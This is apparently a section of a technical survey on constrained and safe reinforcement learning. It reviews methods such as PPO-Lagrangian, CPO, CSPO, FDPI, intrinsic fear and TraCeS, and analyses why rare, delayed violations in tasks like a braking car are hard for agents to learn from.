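Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define expected cost over episodes that begin in a state drawn from a starting distribution μ. In the notation used earlier, the CMDP is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right] \le \xi.$$

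If the problem is small and the dynamics are known, linear programming finds an optimal policy. For larger problems, many algorithms work with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi(\mu) - \lambda\left(V_c^\pi(\mu) - \xi\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training searches for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. λ rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it, but never goes below zero. For a fixed λ, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, so λ is the penalty p of the previous section, except that the algorithm sets its value.

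Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a direct version of this, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the widely used algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, which is how much more reward (or cost) it leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state.
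3. Make actions more likely if their reward advantage exceeds λ times their cost advantage. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one round.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − ξ)), where C is the batch's average cost per episode and η is a step size.

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, works out a new multiplier at every update instead of carrying one over. From the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that solves

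$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi_k}(\mu) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le \xi, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages. The averages are over states that π_k visits and actions that π would take there. The last condition defines the trust region by limiting the KL divergence, which measures how much π's action probabilities differ from π_k's. CPO needs the trust region because its estimates come from episodes collected with π_k. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the estimated reward has the same value and gradient as the true reward at the current policy, but becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. To solve the problem for a neural network, CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence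 as quadratic. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this problem keeps the new policy's cost below

$$\xi + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is ξ + 1,400ε_c. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, expected cost can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty unless ε_c is below about 0.0007. Approximation errors cause further trouble. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), they force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, which may not always work. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym compared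 with the Lagrangian methods.

### One fatal crash per hundred episodes

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause collisions. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of a collision. A limit of 0.01 therefore permits an average of one collision per hundred episodes, so a car that makes two trips a day could crash about seven times a year. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so the same limit permits nearly three collisions at that step per hundred episodes.

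The designer can set a lower limit. Wachi and colleagues point out in their survey that the probability of entering an unsafe state is never more than the expected number of steps spent in one. An undiscounted limit of 0.0001 therefore ensures that at most one episode in ten thousand contains a failure. A limit of zero would rule out failures from the usual starting states, but it works badly with these algorithms. In PPO-Lagrangian, λ could never fall because average cost cannot be below zero, so every accidental crash would raise it permanently. The usual convergence theory also assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible at zero.

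Some algorithms instead limit the average cost of the worst episodes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). This helps when costs vary widely between episodes. But when the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the episode, using CVaR only rescales the limit on expected cost. If one episode in ten thousand ends in a crash, the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes is 0.01, so a CVaR limit of 0.01 at that level is the same as an expected cost limit of 0.0001.

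### Rare dangers hardly affect the average

In the earlier example, a lorry turns off and reveals a wall 45 m ahead, and the gentle braker crashes although full braking would have stopped the car. If this situation arises in one episode per thousand, crashing every time adds at most 0.001 to expected cost, which is a tenth of the limit if the limit is 0.01. If the policy crashes nowhere else, λ falls to zero and the agent is trained on the task reward alone.

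Crashing may earn more task reward than recovering if the trip was nearly over or if each step of a long detour reduces the reward. When the limit on expected cost binds, the optimal policy uses its permitted crashes where each one gains the most reward, which may well be in states where recovery is slow and loses a lot of reward.

The designer can change this by changing μ. If one training episode in ten starts with the wall 45 m away, a policy that always crashes there adds 0.1 to expected cost, which is ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the policy has to recover in at least nine out of ten of those episodes. This works only if the designer knows which states are dangerous and can start the agent in them. A state that no training episode reaches adds nothing to expected cost, whatever the policy would do there. Reachability constraints avoid this averaging because they apply to each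 state separately.

### Many brief violations or one long one

Total cost also ignores how violations are distributed within an episode. Ten separate steps over a limit cost as much as ten in a row, though a motor may survive the first and burn out in the second. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, designed a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, to separate the two cases. For a batch D of episodes, they first compute

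$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau\in D}\ \frac{\text{longest unbroken run of costly steps in } \tau}{\text{length of } \tau}.$$

Ten separate violations in a 50-step episode give 0.02, while ten consecutive ones give 0.2. Eckel and colleagues split training into thirds, keep the highest 10% of the batch values in each third, and average those.

They tested five algorithms on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on Circle2D, a small environment of their own. In Circle2D, the reward grows as the agent approaches the centre of a circle, but touching or entering the forbidden area inside it incurs a cost of 1 per step. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, both violated the constraint on 11% of all training steps. Despite this equal violation rate, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 in the last third of training, while WCSAC had one of 0.50.

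Comparisons between other pairs are harder to interpret. The algorithms that learn only from fresh data, including CPO, collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the others, including WCSAC, collected one. A maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than a maximum over one, so the metric puts the first group at a disadvantage. CPO's lower value on the hardest Circle2D level is convincing because it appeared despite this bias. Each result averages only three training runs.

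A low EMCC doesn't mean a policy is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends. On three of the four Circle2D levels, it had the lowest EMCC late in training because it drove through the forbidden area by the shortest route. The crossing took about nine of the 50 steps, nearly twice the cost limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

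EMCC can be more seriously misleading for fatal accidents. A collision that ends an episode at step 100 is a run of one costly step and scores 0.01, while a harmless five-step excursion scores 0.05. EMCC also does not count the steps between entering an unrecoverable state and the first violation. It measures how long violations last, which is useful for overheating or overspeed, but it does not identify the decision that made a violation unavoidable.

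### Constraints checked one step at a time

A designer could instead require each action to be safe. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes two versions of this requirement. One limits expected cost at each step. If the limit is 0.01 per step and episodes last 100 steps, a policy can meet it and still crash in every episode, provided the crashes are spread evenly over the steps. The other version requires every step to be safe with probability 1. When this condition applies to whole episodes, a policy that meets it from a given start never enters an unrecoverable state.

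The myopia comes from enforcing the condition one step at a time, which allows any action that causes no immediate violation. Suppose the braking car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s. If its only constraint is to avoid a collision during the next 0.1 s, it may hold its speed for 19 more steps without violating the constraint, which leaves it 2 m from the wall. If it then brakes fully, it avoids a collision for one more step, but it ends that step 2.5 cm from the wall at 19.5 m/s, and no action can prevent a collision during the next one.

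A one-step check works well if it keeps the system in recoverable states. The car would be safe if each action had to preserve v² ≤ 2·5·d, the condition for a recoverable state. Safety filters often use such a condition. But most designers do not know the inequality for their system and have only examples of single actions that were safe or unsafe.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, try to infer long-term safety from such examples. Their illustration is a car one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h, which not even a Formula 1 driver could save. They require that, with high probability, every action from the current step to the end of the episode is safe. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, receives only a yes-or-no label for each action and does not know the dynamics, which may be random. To connect these labels to a whole episode,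 the paper makes four assumptions:

- The chance that an action is labelled safe depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown.
- This chance rises smoothly with the score and never levels off completely, so labels always carry some information about the weights.
- Similar states and actions have similar features, so the score cannot jump.
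- The designer knows a conservative policy that keeps the state from moving more than a fixed distance in one step. Other policies may move it further, but only in proportion to how much their actions differ from the conservative ones.

Together, the assumptions limit how fast safety can deteriorate. If the state can change only by a limited amount in each step, so can the score, and an action with a large enough margin now leaves later actions safe as well. The closer the agent keeps to the conservative policy, the smaller the margin it needs. These assumptions replace a stronger one in earlier work, that a known safe action exists in every state, which is false for the car near the wall. The paper reports that LoBiSaRL was safer than existing methods in its experiments without giving up much reward.

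The fourth assumption fits systems with momentum less well. The paper's example of a conservative policy is driving at a low constant speed, but a car already at 20 m/s cannot do this immediately. Even with full braking it travels almost 2 m in the next step, so the fixed distance must be at least that large. A bound that allowed 2 m for each of the 40 steps the car needs to stop would require 80 m of clear road, twice the true stopping distance, because it doesn't account for the car slowing down. The method can therefore be sound but much too cautious near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states.

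### The multiplier reacts late

Another weakness of PPO-Lagrangian is that its multiplier λ lags behind the policy during training, because the algorithm updates λ only after measuring the cost of a batch. Suppose the limit is 25, the step size η is 0.035, and λ must be 1.4 to keep the policy within the limit. If cost drops to 15, λ falls from 1.4 by 0.35 per update and reaches zero after four, at which point the training objective no longer penalizes violations. If cost then jumps to 35, λ takes another four updates to return to 1.4, and the policy continues to violate the limit in the meantime. By then λ may also overshoot and make the policy too cautious, which restarts the cycle.

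When failures are rare, the multiplier λ can fall even though the policy is breaking the limit. If the limit is 0.01 and a policy crashes in 2% of episodes, about two thirds of 20-episode batches contain no crash, and each of those batches lowers λ. A batch with a crash raises λ by more, so λ rises on average even though most updates lower it. Eckel and colleagues mention that Lagrangian versions of SAC, the algorithm WCSAC is built on, have trouble training robustly when violations are infrequent.

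Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts as soon as the measured cost exceeds the limit. CSPO stands for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization. Let g be the excess of cost over the limit and ∇g its gradient, which describes how cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. If cost changed linearly, the smallest change in the parameters that would bring the policy back to the limit would have length

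$$\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|}.$$

An excess of 10 requires a change of length 2 if the gradient's size is 5, but only 0.2 if it is 50. CSPO aims for a fraction α of this change, because the estimates are noisy and the full correction might overshoot. It does so by temporarily raising the multiplier to

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The extra term becomes zero once the policy meets the limit, so it does not change the solutions of the original constrained problem. The ordinary multiplier still adjusts.

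Belouadah and colleagues introduce three metrics for this process. Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which average cost exceeds the limit, counted after the first 30% of training. An epoch in their experiments is 20,000 steps of experience. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until average cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before the violation.

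CSPO was compared with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average cost at the end of training was within the limit on every task. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the highest return of any method that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, three other methods that met the cost limit earned returns over a third higher than CSPO's.

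CSPO also recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks:

| Task | CSPO, epochs to safety | PPO-Lagrangian, epochs to safety |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 |

Among the six methods with reported recovery times, CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without scaling it by the gradient, was faster on the other three and needed only 3.2 epochs on HalfCheetah. The scaling therefore does not always speed up recovery, which Belouadah and colleagues attribute to deliberate caution where cost is very sensitive to the parameters. The methods differ less clearly in how much reward they preserve, since PPO-Lagrangian also kept at least 98% of its return on six tasks, though only 81% to 85% on the other three.

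These results show that training can return to policies with acceptable average cost, but they do not show whether an agent can escape danger within an episode. The gentle braker, which crashes whenever the lorry reveals the wall, has an expected cost of 0.001, so it would never violate a limit of 0.01 and would have no recovery time. A policy could also return to the limit within three epochs by avoiding dangerous areas, without learning to leave them. The correction also depends on an accurate cost gradient, and Belouadah and colleagues say the gradient may become noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous. They leave delayed cost signals to future work.

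### What the standard benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence for these algorithms comes from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. It has 18 main environments, each with a reward for the task and separate costs for safety. The obstacles are rearranged at the start of every episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training.

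Safety-Gymnasium adds robots, tasks and algorithms. Belouadah and colleagues used nine tasks of two kinds. In the locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. In the navigation tasks, it earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for entering unsafe regions. With a cost of 1 per violating step, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 violating steps per episode, so in this benchmark the robot survives a violation and may repeat it.

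These tasks are a weak test for myopic policies. Exceeding a speed limit produces a cost immediately, and the robot can slow down again. In the navigation tasks, a robot with momentum may be unable to stop before an unsafe region, so unrecoverable states can exist. However, the standard measures don't record how long before a violation it became unavoidable. A robot that enters an unsafe region incurs a few units of cost and drives out. A policy that looks only a few steps ahead may therefore score well.

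The benchmarks are also a weak test of recovery. Randomised layouts test whether a policy copes with new arrangements of obstacles, but the evaluation does not deliberately start the robot in dangerous but still recoverable states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ended the episode at a collision in their version of a Safety Gym task, which makes failures permanent but does not lengthen the delay between a mistake and the collision. To expose both myopia and poor recovery, an environment would need failures that occur many steps after the decisive mistake, and its evaluation would need dangerous starting states. Researchers could add such tasks with Safety Gym's tools for building new environments.

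### Costs that really do add up

The CMDP still suits safety problems in which the designer cares about the total cost. Gearbox wear, electricity use and radiation exposure accumulate, and an operator with a hundred machines may reasonably limit the average across them. If one episode uses more energy than planned and another uses the same amount less, the electricity bill doesn't change, so a policy should be free to use energy where it gains the most reward. Requiring every step to stay below a fixed energy limit would reduce reward without reducing total energy use.

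Ray and colleagues also give practical reasons for separating cost from reward. A designer can state a cost limit before training, but cannot check in advance which penalty will give the desired level of safety. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. These arguments support keeping costs separate, but they do not require the designer to limit the average cost.

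The same paper rejects Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent always be able to return, because this requirement forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. That objection does not apply to recoverability as defined here. For example, a robot that welds two parts together cannot undo the weld, but it can still avoid every future collision.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, so a designer can treat wear and collisions differently. For the braking car, the designer could set a high limit on expected total brake wear and add a second cost that applies as soon as the car becomes unrecoverable, like the early penalty that Massiani and colleagues advise. Even a low limit on the expected total of that second cost would permit rare failures.

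## Why rare and late violations are hard to learn from

A well-chosen penalty or cost limit makes an agent safe only if the agent can learn from violations which of its decisions lead to them. When a violation comes long after the decision that caused it, it takes many updates to propagate the cost back to that decision. Rare violations provide few training examples, and a policy produces even fewer as it becomes safer.

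### How a cost estimate travels backwards

Many algorithms learn an estimate of the cost that will follow from each state and adjust the policy to keep it low. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, use an estimate called the constraint decay function. For a policy π, it is

$$F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right],$$

where N is the number of steps from state s to the first violation. If no violation ever comes, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. The function equals 1 in a failure state and 0 in the feasible set of π, and in between it rises as failure gets closer. With γ = 0.97, the discount factor these experiments use for cost, its value 20 steps before a certain collision is 0.54.

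Algorithms usually learn such a function by temporal-difference updates, which correct the estimate for one state with the estimate for the next. When the agent moves from s to s′, the algorithm shifts F(s) a fraction α of the way towards the target

$$c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\gamma F(s'),$$

where c(s) is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The target looks only one step ahead, so news of a collision moves back by one step per update.

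Suppose the braking car holds 20 m/s until it is 30 m from the wall, then brakes fully and collides 20 steps later. Its last chance to stop was at 40 m, 25 steps before the collision. The estimates start at zero, except that the collision's value is fixed at 1, and the algorithm updates the estimates for each run in the order the car passed through the states. The first crash changes only the estimate for the state just before the collision. The second crash reaches one state further back, and the estimate at 40 m doesn't change until the 25th crash.

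It also rises slowly after that. After n identical crashes, the estimate for a state k steps before the collision is γ^k times the probability of at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For α = 0.1, the estimates have reached the following shares of their final values:

| Crashes so far | 1 step before | 10 steps before | 25 steps before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
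| 100 | 100% | 55% | 0% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| 350 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

After 100 crashes, the algorithm's estimates identify the last few steps as dangerous but still do not reflect that the car should have braked at 40 m. A policy trained on these estimates would be myopic even if its objective were sound.

An algorithm can avoid this delay by updating each run in reverse order, or by using Monte Carlo estimates, which average γ^N over complete runs. Either way, the first crash immediately changes the estimate at 40 m, but a Monte Carlo estimate includes all the randomness between the decision and the outcome. A neural network can also speed up learning, because raising its estimate for one state raises it for similar states, although the car may still be able to stop from some of them. Yang and colleagues keep training stable by taking F(s′) from a second copy of the network,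 but this slows learning because the copy moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update.

### How rarely a batch contains a violation

Algorithms that learn from stored experience keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on small random batches from it. If a fraction q of the stored transitions contain a violation, a batch of 256, the size Yang and colleagues use, includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^256.

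| Violations in the buffer | Chance that a batch of 256 contains one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% |

At one violation per 10,000 transitions, only about one batch in 40 contains a violation. A network that predicts zero cost everywhere fits the other 39 very well. A batch would need about 30,000 transitions to have a 95% chance of including a violation.

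Rarity also multiplies the delay. If every crash follows the same 25 steps, each of those steps is as rare in the buffer as the crash itself, so the algorithm draws each one about once every 40 batches. The estimate at 40 m needed about 250 updates of each step to reach half its final value, which would therefore take roughly 10,000 batches.

Replaying old violations does not supply new ones, even though a computer can easily process 10,000 batches. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, training lasts two million steps with one update every two steps, so the algorithm draws each transition about 128 times on average. At one violation per 10,000 transitions, the data would contain only 200 violations. More replay won't reveal a type of failure that none of the 200 illustrates. Prioritised experience replay, which draws transitions more often when the current estimates fit them badly,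 has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues consider it of limited use when the critical samples are rare to begin with.

### Agents that forget a disaster

An agent may learn to avoid a disaster and later repeat it because it has stopped seeing examples. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes this in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the return of each action. Once the agent avoids the disaster, newer experience gradually replaces the old disasters in the replay buffer. Later updates change the network's estimates for those states without any data to keep the estimates low, and eventually the agent tries the fatal action again. Keeping every transition only postpones this, because disasters become an ever smaller share of the data. An agent that stored a separate value for each state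 in a table would not have this problem, because updating one value would not change the others.

The simplest example, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a slope with positions from 0 to 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward grows with height, and the player falls off if it goes past either end. A perfect player would go left above some height and right below it. The DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, which leads over the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

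Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same problem in the Atari game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. At first, a human overseer blocked every such move. After that, the agent could make these moves but received a penalty 46 points larger than the highest return it could earn, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent mostly avoided the forbidden zone, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to the agent periodically forgetting how bad catastrophes were and relearning it by causing more.

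The Pong result separates rarity from delay. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment by moving the paddle up, whereas the decisive error behind a lost point may lie hundreds of frames earlier. The penalty was large and prompt, and the agent still forgot it. Their agent used A3C, which has no replay buffer, so forgetting isn't limited to methods that use one. They then trained a classifier on the human's decisions and let it block dangerous moves permanently. This prevented every catastrophe in Pong but only reduced them about fiftyfold in Road Runner, a game with more varied dangers.

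Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps, where k is called the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm stores the k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that run in a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its states from each buffer, so dangerous states never become rare in its data. Because catastrophes are infrequent, the danger buffer can keep all of its states. The algorithm subtracts λ times the probability predicted for the next state from the DQN's training target, and increases λ gradually during training.

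In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear model also improved the reward in all three Atari games, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before.

The fear radius has to be longer than the time to failure. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius and found that some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. They then used a radius of 20. That would still be too short for the car that starts braking 30 m from the wall. It would mark only states from which the car can no longer stop, and it would put the unrecoverable states between 40 m and 30 m into the safe buffer. The radius must be at least 25 steps to include the decision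 at 40 m.

However, a longer radius can lower the average reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 1%, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.4 out of a possible 1. A longer radius widens the danger zone to include more states that a good policy needs to cross, which increases ε.

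Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this did no better than the plain DQN. Frequent replay can keep the network from forgetting the fatal state, but it does not label the states leading up to it as dangerous. The researchers suspect that the fear model helped because it adds this label.

### The safety paradox

Yang and colleagues argue that violations become harder to learn from as training succeeds. A better policy produces fewer violations, so the estimate of F becomes less accurate, and this harms the policy. They call this the safety paradox. Rare rewards don't have this problem, because an agent that gets better at earning a reward also sees more examples of it.

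Their first theorem concerns a Monte Carlo estimate F̂ from K independent runs that all start in state s. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of N, the number of steps to the first violation, the expected relative error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat F - F|}{F}\right] \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

A safer policy takes longer to fail, so μ is larger and γ^μ is smaller, which increases the second term. A larger variance increases both terms.

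This is an upper bound, and the actual error can be much smaller. With more and more runs, a Monte Carlo estimate converges to the true value, but the second term contains no K and stays the same. The following figures use γ = 0.97 and K = 256, and the last two columns assume that N is roughly normally distributed:

| Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Bound on relative error | Actual relative error | Actual absolute error |
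|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| 50 | 15 | 99% | 2.4% | 0.006 |
| 100 | 30 | 1,760% | 6% | 0.004 |

The relative error grows as violations move further away, as the paradox requires, but far less than the bound does. The absolute error hardly changes because F itself shrinks. Yang and colleagues' algorithm decides whether a state is feasible by comparing the estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.1, so a larger relative error need not lead to more wrong decisions.

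The theorem also assumes that μ and σ² are finite in every state from which the policy might fail, which rules out many policies of practical interest. For example, if a car crashes in 1% of runs and otherwise parks safely forever, N is infinite in 99% of runs, so its mean is infinite.

A second theorem links safety to the variance. It calls one policy safer than another in a state if its next step is less likely to reduce the distance to a violation. Under the following assumptions, the safer policy has at least as large a variance of N:

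- A continuous function measures the distance to a violation and is zero exactly where the constraint is violated. For a car this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle.
- The distance changes by no more than a fixed amount δ in one step. One can then divide the way to the violation into stages of width δ that the agent cannot skip.
- In states far from violation, the time the agent needs for the next stage is only weakly correlated with the time it needs for all later stages.
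- The theorem covers only such distant states, and only if they are infeasible under both policies.
- Under both policies, each step is at least as likely as not to bring the agent closer to a violation.

The last condition is the most restrictive. It describes two policies that both drift towards failure, one more slowly than the other, so the theorem doesn't cover a policy that usually moves away from danger and fails only occasionally.

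Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with a random walk that steps towards the violation with probability p > 0.5 and away from it otherwise. If the violation lies L steps away, then

$$\mu = \frac{L}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^3}\,L.$$

The variance is proportional to L, not L² as in the paper, because the walk consists of L independent stages whose variances add. For L = 10, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the mean from 12.5 to 50 steps and the standard deviation from about 2.7 to 35. At p = 0.51, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation about 1,100.

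The general proof is less secure than this example. It turns the less safe policy into the safer one by changing it one state at a time, and it assumes that each change leaves the variance in every other state unchanged. But a run that starts in another state may pass through the changed one, and then the variance in that starting state changes too. The proof also covers only Monte Carlo estimates, while the experiments use temporal-difference updates. The extension to these updates is an informal argument that the extra variance carries over into the training targets. The theorems make the paradox plausible for policies that drift towards failure, but experiments are needed to test whether it occurs in practice.

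### A second policy that causes violations

Safe policies may produce too few violations to learn from, so feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) trains a second policy to produce more. The main policy maximises reward in states and actions whose estimated F is at most 0.1. Everywhere else it ignores reward and reduces the estimate, so it is trained both to avoid danger and to recover from it. The second policy, called the dual policy, maximises its own estimate of F, which trains it to reach a violation as surely and quickly as possible.

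The main policy normally collects two samples per iteration. Once more than 95% of recent samples count as feasible, the dual policy collects one of the two instead. The total number of samples stays the same, which keeps the comparison with other algorithms fair.

The dual policy's data cannot go straight into training, because they over-represent situations that the main policy rarely enters. FDPI corrects this with importance sampling, which gives each sample the weight

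$$\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_p(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_d(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

where π_p is the main policy, π_d the dual policy and t the step at which the sample occurs. A sample counts for less if the main policy would probably not have got there. These products shrink quickly. If the main policy is half as likely to take each action, the weight after 20 steps is about one in a million, and the violation may as well not be in the data.

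FDPI therefore uses Lagrange multipliers to limit the KL divergence between the two policies in both directions, so the dual policy has to look for violations close to the main policy's usual behaviour. Plots of two navigation tasks show the main policy steering around the hazards while the dual policy takes a similar route through them. The limit of 5 in the experiments is loose, however. If the policies differed by that much at every step, a typical weight after 20 steps would be around e^−100. The correction can only work over long runs if the policies stay much closer together than the limit requires. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 10 on eight tasks, the average cost rose twentyfold, mainly because of one task in which a car pushes a box.

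The main tests cover 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, eight in navigation and six in locomotion, with five training runs each. Averaged over all tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms and nearly the highest return. The cost limit was zero, which suits the Lagrangian baselines badly. The more informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy. These are the results for the last tenth of training:

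| Task | Cost per episode, without / with dual policy | Return, without / with dual policy |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 / 0.09 | 26.5 / 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 / 0.44 | 19.1 / 22.7 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 / 0.01 | 5,351 / 5,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 / 0.00 | 2,809 / 2,832 |

In PointGoal, the cost of 0.09 means about one violating step every eleven episodes. The difference in PointPush is less certain, because the training runs varied by more than the gap between the averages.

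Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer in nearly all tasks, and the cost continued to spike late in training. The dual policy made violations about ten times as common in most tasks. Yang and colleagues also compared the estimates with the true outcomes for 100,000 states in each of four tasks. The errors clustered much more tightly around zero when the dual policy had contributed data. This is better evidence for the paradox than the theorems are, although it shows only that more violating data improve the estimates, not that the variance of N is the reason. The effect also has limits, since the average cost rose from 0.003 to 0.020 times that of an unconstrained agent when Yang and colleagues made the dual policy take over more readily, at a feasible share of 50% instead of 95%.

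FDPI can still miss late failures. With γ = 0.97 and a threshold of 0.1, it classifies a state as feasible even when failure is certain, if that failure is at least 76 steps away, because 0.97^76 is below 0.1. Yang and colleagues note that the threshold is valid only if the number of steps to violation has an upper limit. The benchmark tasks barely test this limitation because most of their costs occur soon.

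FDPI can make training more dangerous, since half the samples may come from a dual policy that causes violations on purpose. Yang and colleagues intend FDPI for training in a simulator, where violations do no damage and only the final policy has to be safe. An agent that learns in the real world would need additional methods for safe exploration. Training in a simulator is reasonable for robots and cars that have good ones, but the dual policy can only find failures that the simulator reproduces.

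### Learning costs from accepted and rejected runs

More violations do not help much if the agent cannot tell which step caused them. Another group of methods uses a late label to work out a cost for every step, which gives an ordinary constrained algorithm immediate feedback. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) does this when nobody has specified the cost or its limit, and a person or monitor only accepts or rejects what the agent did.

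Their model assumes that a violation is irreversible, so a run that has become unacceptable stays unacceptable. The probability that a run has not yet violated the constraint can then only fall as the run goes on. TraCeS writes it as a product with one factor per step:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \hat P_i, \qquad 0 \le \hat P_i \le 1.$$

A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the run from step to step, outputs the factors. Training adjusts them until their product predicts the labels. If the factors of a three-step run are 1, 0.95 and 0.2, the run has a predicted 19% chance of being acceptable, and the last step gets most of the blame.

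The cost of step i is −log P̂_i, which gives 0, 0.05 and 1.61 in this example. If the designer wants at least a share d of runs to be acceptable, the policy has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i -\log \hat P_i\right] \le -\log d.$$

This is an ordinary limit on expected cost, so any CMDP algorithm can enforce it. Low and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian with d = 0.9, which gives a limit of 0.105.

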